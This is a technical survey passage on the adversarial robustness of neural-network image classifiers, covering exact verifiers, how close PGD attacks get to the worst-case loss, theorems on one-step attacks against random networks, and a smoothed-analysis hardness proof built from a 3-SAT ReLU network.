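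### Exact answers come mostly from networks that are easy to verify

Verifiers can reach a definite answer on some very large networks because few of their ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the box of allowed perturbations. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, a certified MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs had on average only 312 that might switch at ε = 0.1. The CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had about 1,900.

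The effect of training is clearest in two networks that share an architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. In the certified network, about 121 ReLUs might switch between active and inactive, and the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image. For more than 95% of the images on this network, it did not have to try both states of any ReLU. In the PGD-trained network, 546 ReLUs might switch, and the verifier took 136 seconds per image and left up to 3% of the test set undecided.

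Even the PGD-trained networks in that study were easier to verify than they would have been with ordinary PGD training. Tjeng and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many weights towards zero, and they had found that networks with more zero weights are easier to verify. They also tested these networks only at ε = 0.1, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained for ε = 0.3 on MNIST. Similarly, the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks trained their networks using a relaxation.

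It is unclear whether this selection makes PGD look better or worse. If few units can switch, the margin is closer to linear, so gradient attacks should do well and the measured gaps would be smaller than those on ordinary networks. But PGD missed 43% of the vulnerable images on the certified network at ε = 0.4, where only about 173 of the 4,804 ReLUs might switch. Having few switching units therefore makes exact search feasible without ensuring that PGD finds the same attacks.

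A network can also become harder to verify without any change in PGD's gap. ReluSplitter, a tool behind one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can switch while every output stays the same. The exact maximum is then unchanged, and so is PGD's result, apart from rounding and the points where a ReLU is exactly at its kink. The rewritten network is still harder to verify, so an undecided instance is not in itself a sign that PGD did badly. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 instances in the benchmark, which includes both the rewritten networks and their originals.

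Tjeng and colleagues instead made a network easier to verify. Their original MNIST network had only 500 ReLUs, about 298 of which might switch, and was trained on a different relaxation. The verifier could only place its adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%, while PGD gave 11.51%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. The ordinary test error hardly changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the range for the adversarial error narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the original network behaves similarly, most of its undecided images were robust, and PGD's figure was only a few percentage points too low.

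The undecided images are probably not a random sample of the test set. An attack quickly finds a violation when the highest margin in the box is far above zero, and a rough upper bound proves robustness when that margin is far below zero, so the cases near zero are the hardest to settle. Images whose nearest adversarial example is just inside the box tend to have margins near zero, and PGD fails most often on these images. Its failure rate could therefore be higher among undecided images than among those that verifiers have settled.

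Faster, incomplete verifiers cannot reliably measure how close PGD comes to the exact maximum. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that complete verifiers often show PGD-trained networks to be strongly robust, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. The difference between PGD's result and a relaxation's upper bound therefore includes the relaxation's error, which can be much larger than PGD's.

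### Large models

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances, but the allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. An attacker who controls one pixel has very few inputs to change, however large the network is. Other large networks in the competition also had few inputs, with two in the benchmark of up to 67 million parameters and five in an image generator of up to 68 million.

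These answers also show only whether a violation exists. A binary search for the exact maximum would need many such answers, and those near the maximum would be the hardest to get. Neither the competition nor the comparisons by Carlini et al. and Tjeng et al. report an exact maximum loss for a large classifier when the attack can change every pixel.

The exact maximum does not appear to be known for any large modern model. The competition's image-classifying transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and the best tool still left 75 of 200 images undecided at a radius of 1/255. For larger models, evaluators can compare two attacks and learn that the weaker one missed something, but they cannot tell how far the stronger one falls short of the maximum.

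## Are random or slightly perturbed networks easier than the worst case?

The exact maximum appears to be unknown for every large trained network, so theorists study networks they can analyse. Some have random weights, like a network before training. Others come from an NP-hardness proof, with a small random change added to each weight. On a random network, a single gradient step almost always finds an adversarial example, and within a small radius it also comes close to the exact maximum. But small random changes do not make every hard network easy.

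### One gradient step on a random network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output, whose sign is the predicted class. With ReLUs it is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x)$$

Each a_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each coordinate of w_j is an independent normal variable with variance 1/d. The input x is fixed and has Euclidean norm √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1.

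The output of such a network is small compared with the size of its input. Each w_j·x is a standard normal variable z. The products of different units average to zero because their signs are independent, so the average of f² equals the average of max(0, z)², which is 1/2. The output is therefore typically about 0.7, whatever the width.

The gradient has about the same size. It is 1/√k times the sum of a_j w_j over the units that are on. Each w_j has length about 1 and about half of the units are on, so the squared length of the gradient is also about 1/2. If f were exactly linear, a step of length |f|/‖∇f‖ would bring the output to zero. This length is about 1, and it is below 2 for about 95% of wide random networks. An input with 784 coordinates has length 28, so a step of length 2 is about 7% of the input's length.

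Random linear functions are also vulnerable to small perturbations. In high dimension, a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed input, so the output is small relative to the product of their lengths. A short step along the weight vector can therefore change the output by more than its original size.

Because the network is not linear, the argument also requires the gradient to stay nearly constant along the step. A step of length 1 at right angles to the input rotates the input by about 1/√d radians, so each hidden unit switches on or off with probability 1/(π√d). For 784 inputs, about 1.1% of the units switch. Each switch adds or removes a vector of length about 1/√k with a random sign. Together, the switches change the gradient by about 0.11, or 15% of its length.

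This is the author's own estimate, and it assumes that the step's direction is independent of the weights, although the gradient depends on them. Bubeck and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the change in the gradient for all directions at once. For smooth activations, they argue that the second derivative is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so a step of constant length changes the gradient very little.

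Bubeck and colleagues then use a short lemma stating that if the gradient changes by at most a share c of its length along the step, the actual change in the output differs from the linear prediction by at most a share c of the predicted change. A step designed to move the output from f to −f therefore flips the sign whenever c is below 1/2. For ReLUs, they add that a step along the sum of all a_j w_j also works, so a single direction that doesn't depend on the input fools the network on most inputs.

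### How wide and how deep the network may be

Daniely and Shacham proved the first theorem of this kind in 2020. They showed that gradient descent with many small steps finds adversarial examples on random ReLU networks of constant depth if each layer is much narrower than the one before. They conjectured that the width condition is unnecessary.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Bubeck and colleagues need the number of hidden units to be at least of order d·log²d and at most about exp(d^0.24). For smooth activations, the width only has to exceed a constant and grow more slowly than exponentially in d. Their results left open ReLU networks with about as many hidden units as inputs, and networks of exponential width.

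Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. Their proof covers networks with one or more hidden layers and almost any activation used in practice. In a network with one hidden layer, the on-or-off pattern at x depends on the first-layer weight matrix W only through the product Wx, so the part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is still random given Wx. The proof redraws that part to work out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step. In its most general form, their theorem shows that the probability of success tends to 1 but not how fast.

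In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved that one gradient step again suffices for deeper ReLU networks if the depth is constant and the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The step is at most of order 1/√d relative to the input, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because a network whose depth grows as a suitable power of d can be almost constant, so that no small perturbation changes its sign.

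The theorem is asymptotic and covers only networks too large for anyone to build. With one hidden layer, its proof requires the narrowest layer to have at least (C·ln D)²⁴⁰ units, where D is the width of the widest layer and C is an unspecified constant. If C is 1 and D is 10,000, that is about 10²³¹ units. However, Bubeck and colleagues found the same behaviour in experiments with deeper random networks, which suggests that it begins at much smaller widths than the proof requires.

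Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that random networks of this type have adversarial examples, but gives no algorithm for finding them. Each position of the input holds a vector. Rotating all these vectors in the same way has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights, which does not change their distribution. A fixed input therefore behaves like a random point among its rotated copies.

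If the network is positive on a substantial fraction of these copies and negative on another, then when d is large, almost every copy lies close to both a positive copy and a negative one. The theorem is informative only for inputs with many channels. A colour photograph has only three, and even with four, Daniely's bound for networks with odd activations, such as the arctangent, allows perturbations longer than the image itself.

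### From some adversarial example to the worst one

All of these theorems guarantee an input that flips the sign of the network's output, but that input need not be the worst one in the threat set.

The bounds that Bubeck and colleagues and Bartlett and colleagues use in their proofs also limit how much the attack can miss. They bound the change in the gradient over a whole Euclidean ball around x, not only along the step. The following inference from these bounds is the author's own. Let G be the length of the gradient at x, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most cG anywhere in a ball of radius R. Then no perturbation in the ball raises the output by more than (1 + c)RG, and a gradient step of length R raises it by at least (1 − c)RG. The step therefore achieves at least a share of

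$$\frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

of the largest possible rise. For c = 0.1 this is 82%, and for a fixed radius it approaches 100% as the network and its number of inputs grow.

A similar bound holds for a box. The coordinates of the gradient are roughly independent normal variables, so the sum of their absolute values is about 0.8√d·G. A full step of the fast gradient sign method raises the linear prediction by ε times this sum. No perturbation in the box is longer than ε√d, so if c now bounds the gradient's change within that distance, the step achieves at least

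$$\frac{0.8-c}{0.8+c}$$

of the largest possible rise. With c = 0.1 that is 78%. For 784 inputs, an ε of about 0.045 is enough to flip a typical output.

For small radii and a stated class of random networks, a single gradient step is therefore optimal to within a stated gap. The radius matters because c grows with it. The proofs require ε to shrink, though possibly slowly, as the number of inputs grows. For perturbations comparable in length to the input, Bubeck and colleagues expect the landscape might be very complicated. They point out that with certain polynomial activations and unlimited width, the random network becomes a spherical spin glass, a much-studied model from statistical physics.

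Montanari and Wu's results do not support the same inference, because they prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient. Another direction could in principle lead to a much higher output.

As described earlier, Deng and colleagues proved that PGD quickly comes close to a local maximum of the loss on random softplus networks. They also show that below some radius, the loss has only one local maximum on the surface of the ball, which is therefore the global maximum. PGD then very probably reaches it, up to a small error that depends on the step size.

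The theorem requires a very wide network and a very small ball. The number of hidden units, m, must be at least of order d^2.5, which is about 17 million for d = 784 inputs if the constant is 1. The radius of the ball must be at most of order 1/(log m)², which is 0.0036 if that constant is also 1. Flipping the sign of a typical output takes a perturbation of length about 1. The theorem therefore covers only perturbations that change the output by well under 1%, where the network is almost linear.

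Deng and colleagues also tested how the landscape changes during adversarial training, using a convolutional network that tells odd from even MNIST digits. They found that PGD started at points of low loss still left them easily after a few epochs, or passes over the training data, but had much more difficulty after many epochs. This may be partly because training reduces the loss and thereby its gradient. The experiment shows that the attack slows down, but not how far below the exact maximum PGD ends.

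Random structure does not always make a network nearly linear. Suppose we draw a graph with 784 vertices by tossing a coin for each possible edge and build its maximum-cut network. As on the four-input cycle, a gradient step from the centre of the box makes no progress. Coming close to the maximum is still easy. We estimate that the largest cut almost certainly has fewer than 83,500 edges, because each of the 2⁷⁸³ cuts has only a tiny chance of exceeding that number. Assigning the vertices to two sides at random cuts about 76,700 edges, or roughly 92% of the largest cut.

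A random assignment of this kind doesn't determine whether the graph has a cut of, say, 83,000 edges, so it doesn't solve the decision version. But the NP-hardness of maximum cut doesn't show that this question is hard for random graphs, because the theorem is about worst-case graphs.

### Why noise might help

The NP-hardness proofs might depend on their exact combinations of weights, in which case a small random change to every weight would destroy the hardness. Random changes have a similar effect on the simplex method for linear programming, which takes exponential time on some contrived problems. Spielman and Teng proved that its expected running time becomes polynomial after random noise is added to the numbers in the problem. Their approach, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the problem and then averages the running time over the noise.

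In a technical report of July 2026, Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to ReLU networks and reaches the opposite conclusion. An adversary chooses a network with all weights and biases between −1 and 1. Each of these numbers q then becomes

$$\tilde q = \mathrm{clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\mathrm{round}_B(q + \sigma Z)\big)$$

where Z is an independent standard normal variable, σ is the noise level, and the rounding keeps B binary digits after the point. Rounding is necessary because an algorithm can only read numbers of finite length. The box and the threshold do not change.

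Soltanalian proves that, unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every choice the adversary makes. This holds even when the noise level is fixed at σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) and the network has one hidden layer whose units each have at most three inputs.

### A 3-SAT network that tolerates errors

A proof based on ordinary 3-SAT can fail because noise affects every clause of a formula. The best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula may violate only one clause out of a million, and the combined noise from the other clauses can hide that violation. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses, even when the formula is guaranteed to be one of the two kinds.

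For each clause, the network has four hidden units. As in the earlier constructions, the inputs range from 0 to 1, and the three parts of a clause have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, with 1 − x for a negated variable x. The clause contributes

$$\tfrac23\sum_{i=1}^{3}\max\!\big(0,\;q_i-\tfrac12\big)\;-\;\max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac{q_1+q_2+q_3}{3}-\tfrac13\Big)$$

At a corner of the box, every part is 0 or 1, and the contribution depends only on how many parts are true:

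| True parts | First three units | Fourth unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the output, and each violated clause adds nothing. For a formula with m clauses, the highest output at a corner is therefore (m − *unsat*)/3, where *unsat* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates.

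No other point of the box gives a higher output. Soltanalian proves this by adding up the losses from all clauses, but each clause can also be checked separately. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 rounded up, gives a corner of the box. If this makes a clause false, its three parts were each at most 1/2 before the rounding. The first three units were then off and the fourth could only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0, and it contributes exactly 0 at the corner.

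A clause that the rounding makes true contributes 1/3 at the corner, and it contributed at most 1/3 before. For any q between 0 and 1, two thirds of max(0, q − 1/2) is at most q/3. The first three units together therefore contribute at most the average of the three parts, and the fourth unit subtracts any excess of this average over 1/3. Hence rounding never lowers a clause's contribution, and the formula for the maximum holds for the whole box. The point where all inputs are 1/2, at which the original *Reluplex* construction fails, gives −1/6 per clause here.

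For a satisfiable formula, the maximum is m/3, or 20m/60. If every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses, the maximum is at most 18m/60. Soltanalian sets the threshold at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side, proportional to the number of clauses.

### How far the noise can move the output

The next step is to bound how much changing the weights can change the output anywhere in the box. Changing a weight or bias that feeds a hidden unit by t changes the unit's input by at most t, because all network inputs lie between 0 and 1. The ReLU does not enlarge this change, and the output weight multiplies it by at most 2 because of the clipping, so the output changes by at most 2t. Changing an output weight has less effect, because it multiplies a hidden value that was at most 2/3 before the noise.

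Each clause has at most 14 weights and biases. If the changes to them all have the same average size, adding up their effects bounds the output's total change, on average, by 23m times that size. A normal variable with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of about 0.8σ, so at σ = 2⁻¹¹ the bound is about 0.009m, which is below the margin of m/60, or about 0.017m.

The changes would use up the whole margin only if their total were almost twice its expected size. Because the changes are independent, the probability of this falls exponentially as their number grows. Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the network's answer with probability at most e^(−m/8), where m is the number of clauses. Copying the formula 64 times with new variables guarantees at least 64 clauses, which keeps this probability below 0.04%.

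Recomputing the effects and the margin by hand confirms these constants and shows that the bound is conservative. Soltanalian allows for rounding as coarse as the noise, but the construction uses at least 20 binary digits. With that finer rounding, the same formula gives a probability of about e^(−2.9m).

The answer can also stay the same under much more noise than the proof allows. Soltanalian tested small formulas with three variables and eight clauses, computed the exact maximum of each noisy network, and combined the results into larger networks of independent blocks. At σ = 0.042, about 86 times the noise in the theorem, the answer was unchanged in 69.5% of cases for a single block and 99.1% for a network of 128 blocks. At σ = 0.063, the noise shifted the maximum systematically in one direction, and adding more blocks no longer brought the success rate to 100%. These networks are easy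 to solve because they split into small blocks, so the tests don't show that finding the answer remains hard under this much noise.

### From a fast verifier to a fast algorithm for 3-SAT

Suppose that some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network. It would then give a randomized algorithm for Håstad's problem:

1. Build the network for the formula and add the noise with a random number generator.
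2. Run the verifier, but stop it after 100 times its expected running time. It exceeds this limit with probability at most 1%.
3. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier finds that the output can exceed the threshold, and "not satisfiable" otherwise.

The generator can only approximate the normal distribution, which adds an error of at most 1%. This error and the chance that the noise changes the answer give the algorithm a total error probability of about 2%. Since Håstad's problem is NP-hard, the algorithm would place all of NP in BPP. A check by hand of this step and the reduction turned up no errors.

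By this report's own extension of the argument, the same networks also limit how close attacks can get to the highest output. If the formula is satisfiable, the noisy network's highest output is very probably above 0.323m when m is large. If every assignment violates at least 10% of the clauses, it is very probably below 0.31m. An attack that reached 98% of the highest output would therefore distinguish the two cases. So unless NP lies in BPP, no polynomial-time attack can reach 98% of the highest output with reasonable probability on the noisy version of every network.

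Soltanalian notes that maximum cut would give a similar result, because finding a cut guaranteed to be more than 16/17 the size of the largest is also NP-hard, and the margin again grows with the size of the graph.

### What the noise theorem leaves open

Most of this proof deals with keeping the noise fixed as the network grows. If the noise instead shrinks in proportion as the network grows, a constant margin is enough. In the maximum-cut classifier, for example, the highest margin is either at least 1/2 or at most −1/2, and noise well below one over the number of edges has only a small probability of reversing that answer. The usual definition of smoothed polynomial time also lets the running time grow polynomially in 1/σ. Under this definition, the ordinary NP-hardness proof already rules out a fast verifier for all noisy networks, again unless NP lies in BPP.

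The theorem at fixed noise depends on the network being sparse. Soltanalian adds noise only to existing connections, and each hidden unit has at most three. In a fully connected layer with n inputs, the missing connections would become zero weights that also receive noise. The same bound then allows noise of only about 1/(400n), or 0.000003 for 784 inputs, though a sharper argument might allow more. Most trained networks have many connections per unit, so the fixed level of 2⁻¹¹ does not apply to them.

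Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorem does not rule out polynomial-time verifiers for networks with a fixed number of inputs, few units that can switch, or large margins created by training. The work is recent and by a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text.

A network with independent random weights is extremely unlikely to be close to a hard one. The smallest networks in the proof have up to 900 weights and biases. If 900 such values were drawn independently and uniformly between −2 and 2, the chance that they all fell within 2⁻¹¹ of their values in a given hard network would be about 2⁻¹⁰⁸⁰⁰. The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible, since gradient steps can succeed on nearly all random networks even if the networks near every hard one are also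 hard.

### Networks that training produces

Trained weights fit neither model. Every training step adjusts them together in response to the same data, so they are no longer independent, and nobody has chosen them to encode a formula. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start from random weights stay nearly linear during training.

Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that trained networks are not nearly linear, at least at the usual perturbation radius. On the ordinarily trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one step of the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to 32.7%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 3.5%. On a nearly linear network, the two attacks would do about equally well. Adversarial training can move a network even further from linearity, as catastrophic overfitting shows. Bubeck and colleagues call it an open challenge to explain theoretically why several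 steps succeed where one fails.

Some theorems cover trained networks, but they concern whether adversarial examples exist. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir on ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If training converges to a network that classifies all its training examples correctly, and there are at most about √d of them, where d is the number of inputs, then the network has adversarial examples. MNIST images have 784 inputs, so √d is 28, far below the 60,000 images in the training set. The theorem also doesn't show how close PGD comes to the exact maximum.

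A proof about typical trained networks would need a precise distribution over networks and inputs. Proving that the inner maximization is easy would require showing that an efficient attack comes close to the exact maximum with high probability over this distribution. Proving that it is hard would require a reduction from a problem that is hard on average, and the reduction would have to produce networks that training generates with reasonable probability. Existing reductions instead write the weights down directly.

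One can also look for a property that makes a network easy, without assuming a distribution over networks. A network is easy if its gradient changes little over the whole threat set, because the bound (1 − c)/(1 + c) for a Euclidean ball holds for any network, trained or random. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, which keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned, pushes training toward such networks.

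For a trained network, though, someone would have to establish c. Comparing gradients at sampled points gives only a lower bound on c, since the gradient may change more elsewhere. Finding an upper bound is itself a verification problem, and Jordan and Dimakis's theorem about the largest slope in a region suggests that it can also be hard in the worst case.
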